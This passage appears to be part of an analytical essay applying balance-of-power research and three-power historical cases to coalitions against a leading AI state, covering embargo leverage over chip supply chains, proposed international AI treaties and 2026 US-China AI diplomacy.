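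The results also depend on what counts as balancing. Levy and Thompson look at alliances, but Fiammenghi prefers to measure whether the leader became less secure. During the Napoleonic Wars, many states joined France, Austria fought it almost alone in 1809, and Russia had little help in 1812. Counting states would suggest that bandwagoning was normal, yet a few great powers repeatedly threatened France's survival. Fiammenghi's measure is probably more useful to a leader estimating its leverage, because the second follower's choice can matter more than the choices of a dozen small states.

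Most of this evidence comes from Europe and the seas that Europeans dominated. *The Balance of Power in World History*, a 2007 volume edited by Stuart Kaufman, Richard Little and William Wohlforth, examines international systems elsewhere. Fiammenghi cites it for cases in which balancing failed across a whole system, and mentions Macedon and Rome as states whose potential strength was too great for their opponents. Levy and Thompson warn that what they found in Europe and at sea probably doesn't generalise to other systems.

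### Why did no coalition form against the United States?

In the early 1990s, Kenneth Waltz and Christopher Layne predicted that new great powers would arise to counterbalance the United States. Layne later conceded the predictions were "obviously" wrong, but defended the reasoning and thought China's rise might gradually prove it right.

Fiammenghi offers another explanation, in which a state's security rises, falls and then rises again as the state becomes more powerful. At first, more power attracts allies and deters enemies. Once the state has more than about a third of the system's military capabilities, its power begins to frighten allies and neutral states into opposing it. At about 45%, the others give up and join it. Fiammenghi takes the one-third figure from Levy and Thompson's European study and the 45% figure from Thompson's work on systems with one dominant state, and admits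 that the one-third figure may look somewhat arbitrary.

If all the other states combined against a leader with 45% of the system's capabilities, the contest function would give them a 55% chance of winning at m = 1 and 65% at m = 3. Wohlforth argues that states give up at this point despite those odds because alliances are hard to form and run, so a leader can be safe with less than half of the system's capabilities.

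These percentages are hard to apply to a system of three powers. An equal share is then one third, so the strongest state has more than that unless all three are equal. The leader with a capability of 5 in the earlier examples has half of all capability and would be past Fiammenghi's upper threshold, even though a coalition could cut its chance of winning from 82% to 50% at m = 3.

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that the United States was too far ahead for others to balance against it. Levy and Thompson ask why nobody had done so earlier, while it was still rising. Fiammenghi replies that the Soviet Union roughly matched the United States for decades, then the Soviet collapse opened a very wide gap without warning. China, Russia and Iran might have disliked the result but couldn't challenge it, while many other countries benefited from it.

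Other scholars argued that states were resisting the United States without forming a military alliance. Robert Pape and T. V. Paul both wrote in 2005 about this "soft balancing", the use of diplomacy, international institutions and economic measures to make a leader's policies harder to carry out. Brooks and Wohlforth challenged the idea the same year in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*. Soft balancing is difficult to test because a vote against Washington at the United Nations is evidence of it only if the government was trying to limit American power. The government might instead have voted that way over a trade dispute, to please its own voters or because it thought a policy was foolish.

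States can also balance by building up their own strength. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours American military restraint, calls this internal balancing, as opposed to external balancing through alliances. China's military growth could be an example, although China might have bought more weapons anyway as it grew richer. If it is an example, the United States gained a strong opponent even though no coalition formed against it for a generation.

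### Systems with three great powers

Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, studies systems that had exactly three great powers and finds no clear modern example that lasted. Motin claims that such systems have more major wars than systems with two great powers or with more than three, and that the two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest. Motin also claims that if one power suddenly declines, the other two race to seize its territory and resources.

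Motin tests these claims on one ancient Mediterranean system and two Chinese ones. The wars in the table are "central wars", meaning intense conflicts that involve most of the great powers and could threaten the survival of at least one.

| System | Powers, strongest first | Soldiers | Central wars | Did the two weaker powers ally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean, 281–202 BC | Egypt, Seleucid Empire, Macedon | 70,000–75,000; 60,000–70,000; 40,000 | 4 | Yes, though Macedon often left the fighting to the Seleucids |
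| Three Kingdoms, AD 214–264 | Wei, Wu, Shu | 500,000; 230,000; 102,000 | 3 | Yes, after 222 |
| Late Northern and Southern Dynasties, AD 535–577 | Eastern Wei, Liang, Western Wei (at the start) | 200,000; 100,000; 50,000 | 2 | No open alliance |

The army sizes are rough and come from different years. Some states also changed names or rank. Eastern Wei became Northern Qi, Chen replaced most of Liang, and Western Wei became Northern Zhou and overtook the southern state.

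#### More war?

The three systems had nine central wars in 174 years, or one every 19 years. Motin counts one every 35 years in systems with two great powers and one every 39 years in systems with more than three. A larger dataset gives 31 and 85 years for those two types of system.

Nine wars is a small sample. If central wars broke out at random, once every 35 years on average, a 174-year period would still contain nine or more about 7% of the time. Motin also says that the whole Three Kingdoms period could count as one long conflict, which would leave seven wars. At least that many would occur about 23% of the time. The comparison with systems of more than three powers is stronger, especially if the true interval between wars in those systems is 85 years.

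The second-strongest power attacked first in seven of the nine wars, and the weakest in none. Motin suggests that the second power has the most to gain from destroying the leader and that it expects the third not to help the leader. The second follower was also the most eager to fight in Polborn and Polborn's model.

#### Do the two weaker powers ally?

Motin argues for the second claim with an example of three states whose capabilities are 9, 6 and 3. If the weakest helps the strongest defeat the second, and the two divide the defeated state's capability in proportion to their own, the weakest ends up with about 5 and its partner with 13. If the weakest helps the second defeat the strongest instead, it ends up with 6 and its partner with 12, so it is still weaker than its partner, but by less.

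This leaves out the chance of losing. The weakest power would fight at 9 against 9 alongside the second, and at 12 against 6 alongside the strongest. If losers keep nothing, it expects 3 either way at m = 1, but at m = 3 it expects 4 by helping the strongest and 3 by helping the second. So in a decisive war the weakest would gain more on average by joining the strongest, and Motin's argument has to rest on what the weakest power's partner might do to it afterwards.

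Weaker states have sometimes allied against the leading state and sometimes sided with it. Macedon and the Seleucid Empire made a lasting peace after a short war in 279 BC, and in 260 BC they attacked Egypt together. Shu and Wu were allies against Wei for about forty years. But in AD 217 Wu, then the weakest of the three, declared allegiance to Wei, the strongest. When Shu attacked Wei two years later, Wu attacked Shu and took its eastern territory. Wu turned against Wei only after defeating Shu.

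The third system is the least convincing example. The two weaker states fought the strongest state more often than they fought each other, but that is weaker evidence than an alliance would be. Motin writes that they "clearly refrained from attacking each other" until Northern Qi was defeated in 577, yet also describes Western Wei invading Liang in 550 and taking its capital in 555.

The Mediterranean case depends on which state was the strongest. Motin chooses Egypt because it had more revenue, a slightly larger army and the best fleet. But the Seleucid Empire had about 14 million people to Egypt's 7 million. If the Seleucid Empire was the strongest, Macedon had allied with the leading state, and the case would count against the second claim.

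#### What happens when one power collapses?

The third claim has the best support, with four examples. When rebellion and a king's death threw Egypt into turmoil, Macedon and the Seleucid Empire secretly agreed in 203 BC to divide Egypt's territories and attacked the following year. Egypt had tried and failed to improve relations with both. Egypt and some Greek cities then asked Rome to intervene, and its intervention ended the three-power system.

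In the Chinese examples, states competed for the territory of weakened states. Wu failed to save its ally Shu from Wei in 263–264, so it tried to seize eastern Shu before Wei could. After civil war broke out in Liang in 548, both northern states took land from it. Northern Qi's leadership and army declined from the 560s. Chen took territory from it in 573 and tried to take more in 577, as Northern Zhou was conquering Northern Qi.

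In each case, a power that held back would have let its rival take everything. The gains could change how the states ranked. Western Wei had about 50,000 troops in the 550s, when it was absorbing much of Liang. By 575, as Northern Zhou, it had 170,000, thanks partly to these conquests and partly to military reforms. By 577 it had destroyed the state that was once the strongest of the three.

#### How much can three cases support?

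Motin chose three systems that differ in almost everything except the number of great powers, so a pattern found in all three is more likely to result from that number. But two of the systems are Chinese, and all three predate nuclear weapons.

The choice of cases also affects the result. Some scholars count the second half of the Cold War as a three-power system. Motin leaves it out because China had no nuclear force that could reliably survive a first strike. Including it would add a period with no central war, in which China, the weakest of the three, moved towards the stronger American-led side.

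Motin considers China, Russia and the United States today's three great powers, and expects China and Russia to stay together against the United States. This ranking is based on armies and nuclear weapons, so it is of little use for judging the Netherlands or South Korea, which matter in AI because of what they make.

### Why do coalitions fail to form?

A lead too large to match can't fully explain why weaker states sometimes fail to ally against a leader. Wei had about 60% of the soldiers and 70% of the people in its system, yet Shu and Wu stayed allied against it. The Yangzi River and the mountains protected them, and Wei had to guard long borders. Nobody allied against Portugal or the Netherlands, even though, in Fiammenghi's view, neither was anywhere near dominance.

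Distance could explain why sea powers face fewer coalitions, but sea powers also tend to want trade more than territory, and Levy and Thompson's comparison can't easily separate the two explanations. Russia is a more useful case because it borders China and is an ocean away from the United States, yet has sided with China. Motin argues that it did so because its core territory is thousands of miles from China but close to NATO. Distance can therefore explain Russia's choice only if it is measured from the leader's forces and allies rather than from the leader's homeland.

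If states fail to ally against a leader because of free riding, they should want the leader stopped but leave the work to others. Macedon's behaviour fits this, though the sea also protected it from Egypt. The Napoleonic Wars point instead to fear of the leader's strength. Austria and Prussia supplied troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812, then turned against him in 1813, after he had lost most of his army. His losses would have given states that feared France more reason to join the war against him, but free riders less, because Russia was already winning.

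Uncertainty about intentions should matter most when a leader's behaviour changes but its power doesn't. Levy and Thompson's finding that states react to specific threats from sea powers supports this. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is another test, because it changed many governments' view of the United States without making the country much stronger. France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion but didn't form a military alliance. Their opposition suggests that intentions mattered. They may have stopped short of an alliance because the American lead was too large to counter, or because they believed the United States would never attack them.

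### Is an AI leader more like a land power or a sea power?

Levy and Thompson's two patterns suggest that an AI leader resembling a European land power should expect more opposition as it approaches dominance, while more countries may ally with a leader resembling a commercial sea power as its lead grows.

The economics of AI look more like those of sea power. *Sea Power*, which tests an economic model on more than two dozen navies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, attributes the concentration of naval power to high fixed costs and the need for expensive equipment. Frontier AI has both. An AI leader can also profit by selling access to its models without taking anyone's territory, and its customers may prefer a good supplier to an equal balance of power.

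Nineteenth-century Britain could dominate the seas, but it could not march on Paris or Moscow. A state with an AI system that could disable another country's infrastructure or find its hidden nuclear forces would not have that limit. Other governments might then fear the state's capabilities even if it had behaved well, as European states feared the strongest land power.

The sea-power pattern therefore seems to be the better guide while an AI lead consists mostly of products that other states want to buy. The land-power pattern seems to fit better once the lead threatens those states' ability to defend themselves. Governments may disagree about when that change has happened, since the same model can be sold as a commercial service and used to plan a cyberattack.

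Motin's finding about collapsing powers may apply less well to AI. Macedon and the Seleucids both had to hurry to take Egypt's land because neither could have what the other took, but two rivals can each copy the same AI model without depriving the other. They would still have to compete for chip factories and skilled engineers, and a leader whose advantage depended on those could lose them quickly if it weakened.

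## What could a coalition bring against an AI leader today?

The earlier examples gave the second follower a capability of 3 and the middle power 2, and usually assumed that together they had 5. Money adds up this way, because two governments with $50 billion each can buy about as many chips as one with $100 billion. But two countries whose best AI models are each a year behind the leader's can't combine them into one that matches it.

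### Does AI power add up?

Jack Hirshleifer, whose contest functions appeared earlier, also studied how contributions combine into a common result. Sometimes they add up. In his "best shot" case, only the largest contribution counts, as when several batteries fire at an incoming missile and a single hit saves the city. In a "weakest link" case, only the smallest counts, as when each family on an island maintains a section of the sea wall and the water comes in at the lowest point.

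If a coalition's AI power depended only on its most capable member (the "best shot" case), powers with capabilities of 3 and 2 would have a combined capability of 3. The middle power's support would be worth nothing to either side.

But a state runs many copies of its model, so its power depends on how many chips it has as well as on how good the model is. Suppose capability is the quality of a state's best model multiplied by its quantity of chips. The leader has a model of quality 1 and 5 units of chips, the second follower 0.8 and 3.75, and the middle power 0.5 and 4. That gives the usual capabilities of 5, 3 and 2. If the two weaker powers ally, the middle power can run the second follower's model instead of its own. Their combined capability is then 0.8 × 7.75, or 6.2, which is more than the leader's 5.

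| How the coalition's power combines | Its capability | Leader's chance, m = 1 | Leader's chance, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the best member counts | 3 | 0.625 | 0.82 |
| Capabilities add up | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Allies run the best model on all their chips | 6.2 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

The leader can also share its model with the middle power, which would raise their joint capability to 9 and the leader's chance of winning to 0.75 at m = 1. The swing is then 0.30, up from 0.20 in the earlier auction. So a middle power with a poor model and many chips may be a more valuable ally than you would expect from its own AI.

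This depends on the stronger partner handing over its best model, which the middle power could keep after the alliance ended.

Allies would find it harder to pool chips to train a new model. Developers can spread a training run over several data centres, but this makes it less efficient. If it halved efficiency, the allies' 7.75 units of chips would be equivalent to about 3.9, hardly more than the second follower's own 3.75. The allies could avoid this loss by moving the chips to one site, but the host country could then seize them.

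Energy has a similar limit, since a country with spare electricity can usually contribute it only by hosting data centres. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has done this for the leader. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, the UAE used its capital, energy and location to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data centre programme, and got access to advanced models in return.

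### What could other countries withhold?

A coalition doesn't need AI of its own to hurt a leader that depends on imports. Its chance of success depends on whether its members supply different inputs or the same one. Suppose three countries each have an independent 70% chance of keeping to an embargo. If each is the only source of a different essential input, the embargo has a 97% chance of working, because only one of them has to keep to it (a "best shot" problem). If all three make the same input, the chance falls to 34%, because the leader needs only one of them to keep selling (a "weakest link" problem).

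A leader should worry most about inputs that have a single source. The clearest example is the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon to make chips and come from the Dutch company ASML. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes these machines as a potential "weapon" that could cut any country off from advanced chips.

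The table lists the main assets that others could use against the United States. The timings are rough judgements based on how each asset is used, since nobody has tested most of them.

| Asset | Main holders | How soon withdrawal would hurt | How soon the leader could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | Slowly, because existing machines keep working while new factories wait | Several years |
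| Advanced chip fabrication | Taiwan, South Korea | Within months, as deliveries of new chips stop | Several years, though plants on American soil would help |
| Memory chips | South Korea | Within months | Sooner, because the United States has a producer of its own |
| Gallium, germanium and antimony | China | When stockpiles run low | Once other countries expand their refining |
| Markets for AI services | European Union, Japan, India and others | Revenue falls at once, capability only later | Partly, through government spending or other customers |
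| Data | Countries with large health or industrial records | Slowly, because the leader keeps what it has | Often quickly, from other sources |
| Means to attack or disrupt data centres | Nuclear and cyber powers, including China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom | At once | Only by building better defences, which could take years |

Most of these assets affect how fast the leader grows, not the power it already has. An American data centre would keep working if Taiwan stopped exporting chips tomorrow. Suppose a leader with power 5 faces a coalition with power 5 and expects to reach 10 in a year, but an embargo keeps it at 5. On the first day, the leader's chance of winning is 50% with or without the embargo. A year later it is still 50%, whereas without the embargo it would have been 67% at m = 1 or 89% at m = 3.

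An embargo therefore has to start early, and it gives the leader a reason to do without its suppliers. Researchers at the AI company Conjecture think that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's AI programme, but that the superpower would probably build its own supply chain within a handful of years. Liu gives the example of Japan, which restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019. South Korea responded by developing its own industry. Chemicals are presumably much easier to replace than lithography machines, which contain parts from many countries.

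The leader can retaliate too. Liu notes that the United States has used its rules on foreign products to deny China chip-design software. A European or Korean company that lost the same software would struggle to design its next product. American law also makes data a weak asset. The US Cloud Act lets American authorities demand data from American-owned servers abroad, so a country that stores its records with an American company can't be sure of withholding them.

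Some dependencies would help a coalition only against China. Liu reports that Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of China's silicon, even though China is the largest source of the raw material. If China became the leader, the same middle powers could use a different set of assets against it.

### How large is the lead?

Estimates of the gap in time are rough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, the next closest developer elsewhere would probably need a couple of years. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and it based these round figures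 on another organisation's public index of model performance. The estimate dates from November 2025, so its age is now about twice the six-month lead. Anthropic's 2026 estimate of at least several months is consistent with it.

To convert a lead in months into a ratio of capabilities, we need to know how quickly AI power grows. A six-month lead could correspond to very different ratios, depending on the growth rate.

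| Time for AI power to double | Leader's capability relative to the second follower's | Leader's chance, m = 1 | Leader's chance, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 2 months | 8 | 0.89 | 0.998 |

A six-month lead could give a modest advantage or make winning nearly certain, because the same lead in time means a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. A middle power two years behind would have a quarter of the leader's AI capability if capability doubled every year, and 1/64 if it doubled every four months. In the second case, almost all of its value to a coalition would come from its chips, factories and weapons rather than its own models.

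Even these ratios cover only AI. A test of model quality doesn't measure how many copies a state can run, whether its armed forces have learned to use them, or how well its opponent has protected its networks. If both countries' models can already find a way into a power grid, the better model may add little to that attack. The public index also leaves out systems that companies or governments keep secret. And China has nuclear weapons, which a six-month lead in software doesn't remove. I would treat the gap as evidence about which country is ahead, but as very weak evidence about p.

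### What would hold a coalition together?

A halt to dangerous AI development would protect every country, whether or not it helped, so countries have the same incentive to free ride on an embargo or a confrontation as on a war to stop a growing leader. Several groups have designed coalitions meant to overcome this free riding.

#### An agreement among middle powers

Conjecture's researchers propose a treaty that middle powers could start without either superpower. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of non-members' AI services. If a country outside the agreement continued dangerous research, the penalties would rise in steps from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Members would take each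 step together so that the target couldn't retaliate against one country alone.

The treaty would take effect only when its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. This addresses the fear of going first, because a government that signs early gives up nothing until enough others have joined. But GDP and population measure market size, while the coalition's strongest assets are a few factories. By rough figures, the European Union and India could together meet both thresholds. They would bring ASML into the coalition, but not Taiwan or South Korea.

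Even after a coalition forms, its members need a reason to stay. Suppose a member loses 0.02 by taking part in an embargo and would gain 0.2 if the embargo succeeded. Staying is then worthwhile only if its participation raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. The sole supplier of a vital machine could easily make that much difference, while one more country refusing to buy American AI services probably could not. But the leader would also make its best offer to the sole supplier to get it to leave.

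Critics of the proposal objected that the superpowers would accept enormous economic losses if they thought superintelligence was two to five years away. The authors largely agreed, and said they had included the right of self-defence for this reason. They thought economic measures might at least slow the programmes down while middle powers prepared stronger military deterrence.

The other objection was that the United States could pressure members one at a time and make early defection attractive. The authors conceded that their first version had not dealt with this, and suggested heavy penalties for leaving. They also argued that a government would be hard to tempt if it believed that even a successful American superintelligence would leave its own state powerless. That is probably true, but the coalition would then rest mainly on a shared belief about AI that few governments have so far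 expressed.

#### Many hands on the off-switch

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy builds on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the idea that rivals will sabotage any bid for dominance. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing into a few monitored sites, develop AI there and share the results. Member states would keep their own means of shutting the sites down. The suggested threshold for ordering a shutdown is about 30% of members. In a body of 20 countries, six could order one, so a leader protecting a project would have to win over 14 of the other 19. The low threshold makes bribery expensive, but it also lets a minority stop work that most members want.

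This arrangement works only if the leader joins, and the proposal relies on France, the United Kingdom and other European states to get it to do so. They would form an early coalition, make their nuclear forces harder to destroy, and announce in advance that certain AI projects would threaten their security. They would respond to such projects with trade restrictions at first, and could escalate to conventional missile strikes on data centres.

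Conjecture's researchers are sceptical of nuclear threats by middle powers because the limits would have to be vague and a nuclear response can't begin small. The ladder of milder responses addresses the second problem, but each step still exposes the country that takes it. Germany would benefit from a French warning without issuing its own, as France would from a British one. The strategy's author doubts that France would act before AI systems were doing a substantial part of AI research, and isn't sure that the approach would do more good than harm.

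The strategy's precedent for quick cooperation is the European Coal and Steel Community. France proposed it in May 1950, six governments signed the treaty in April 1951, and its institutions began work in the summer of 1952. That was fast for a treaty, but it still took more than two years, and the members didn't have to coerce a superpower.

#### A coalition that includes the leader

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) starts by noting that rivals have often fought together against a common danger. Athens and Sparta united against Persia, Britain and the Soviet Union united against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. MIRI argues that the United States and China would have as much reason to cooperate if they believed superintelligence could destroy them both.

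Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would give these two countries the only initial seats on an executive council. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Each side would verify the other's compliance by tracking AI chips and using its own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds sanctions against countries that refuse and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military operations against their facilities.

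This largely avoids the problem of an embargo by weaker states, because the two countries with the most to give up would enforce the agreement. It also leaves middle powers with little leverage. They could join the council if they had significant power or some specific hold over AI development, but the two founders would decide.

The historical comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because MIRI chose coalitions that formed, so its list can't show how often rivals facing a common danger failed to unite. In each case, the enemy was another state or armed group, and no member had to give up its own best weapon to defeat it. MIRI accepts that it is reasonable to object that the threat from AI is neither clear nor external. It also says coalitions last only as long as the threat does, and a government that thought it had solved the safety problem might decide the threat was over.

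Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine when two such countries would stop racing out of self-interest. They assume that racing is faster but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, while pausing is safe. The crucial number is C, the cost of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely.

If two states are equally capable, the winner gets everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that both race when C is below about 1.6. Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each pauses only if it expects the other to, so the result depends on trust. When one state is ahead, there are also conditions under which the leader pauses and the other races to overtake it.

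Roussel and colleagues model only two states and leave larger groups to future work, but they expect from earlier research that more competitors would leave less room for a moratorium. Extending their formulas to three equal states supports this: the lower limit rises from about 1.6 to 2.4, and the upper one from 8.9 to about 12. With a third competitor, each state is less likely to win if everyone pauses, so it gives up less by racing. A middle power that only supplies chips wouldn't have this effect, because it isn't trying to win.

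#### Small partnerships

Liu, writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, prefers small groups in which each country contributes something different. One example is the supply chain for chips that use light to carry data. The French company Soitec makes the base material, Tower Semiconductor in Israel makes wafers, and Lumentum in the United States and Sivers in Sweden make lasers.

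Free riding is much less of a problem in a small group, because each member can see who isn't contributing and the loss of one partner hurts all the others. But this group includes an American company, so it would be little use in an embargo against the United States. Liu's aim is "balanced interdependence", in which no country can coerce another without serious harm to itself. This arrangement could protect members from bad terms without giving them the power to stop an American AI programme.

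Liu calls complete self-reliance in AI an illusion, yet South Korea did replace the Japanese chemicals. A leader can escape a coalition's pressure without making everything itself, as long as it replaces the few things the coalition controls.

### Could growth leave every coalition behind?

All these plans assume that the others will still have something the leader needs. That would be unlikely if the United States ended up producing 99% of the world's output, as Forethought forecasts it could. To go from half of the world's capability to 99%, a leader's capability would have to double about 6.6 times relative to everyone else's. At one doubling a year, this would take more than six years, long enough to negotiate a treaty and for an embargo to have an effect. At one doubling every three months, it would take 20 months, less time than the Coal and Steel Community needed to open its offices.

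*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, also by Conjecture's researchers, gives a reason to expect the faster case. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the country with the best system also improves fastest, so its advantage can only grow. Rivals that foresee this are likely to attack before it is too late. Otherwise, the race ends with one country dominant or with humanity losing control of the AI.

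But a leader can't double its capability every three months without many more chips, and for now it needs other countries to make them. An embargo would therefore be most effective at the start of explosive growth. This makes the forecast a good reason to organise a coalition early rather than wait to see whether the growth happens.

Nuclear weapons would probably keep their value longer than supplies would. According to the multi-sovereign strategy, even after AI reached human level, the United States would need more than three to five years to gain a decisive military advantage over a nuclear-armed state. This estimate is a guess, and it depends on France and the United Kingdom keeping their forces secure.

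AI progress might also slow. Segal stresses in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI's effect on geopolitics depends on the path the technology takes. Conjecture's researchers think that if progress levels off before AI can automate its own development, outcomes would no longer depend on AI capability alone. They would still expect middle powers to lose diplomatic influence if American or Chinese companies automated much of those powers' economies.

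### What have governments done?

No government has joined a coalition of the kind that Conjecture or the multi-sovereign strategy proposes. Middle powers have mostly invested in their own industries or made separate deals with a superpower. Liu describes a British government unit that invests in AI companies, including the drug-design firm Isomorphic Labs. Vietnam wants to raise its share of the world's chip packaging and testing from 1% to 8% within ten years. *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) argues that middle powers should stop racing to build frontier AI and compete to use it best, while looking for economic bottlenecks they could occupy.

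After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither announcement mentions limits on development.

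The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, speaking on 10 November, expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of them. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences.

Six days later, the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a reposted news report, exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company involved is headquartered in the United States. Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration with Washington only the day before, but its support for the leader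 did not exempt it from a measure aimed at the second follower.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. The same day, Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The coalition MIRI has in mind would need such rules, so it still looks a long way off.

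A deal between the two strongest powers could weaken everyone else's position, because middle powers can demand less in return for their support when the top two stop competing for it. An incident channel may make an accidental war less likely, but it doesn't weaken other countries in this way, because it changes neither power's capability and doesn't stop either from seeking allies.

China can also still restrict its mineral exports. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that Beijing had suspended its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that the suspension was due to expire later in November. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the new chip rules. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness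 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* gives 10 January 2027 as the end of their trade truce. So far, China has used its control of supplies to bargain for itself, and the middle powers have not yet used theirs together.
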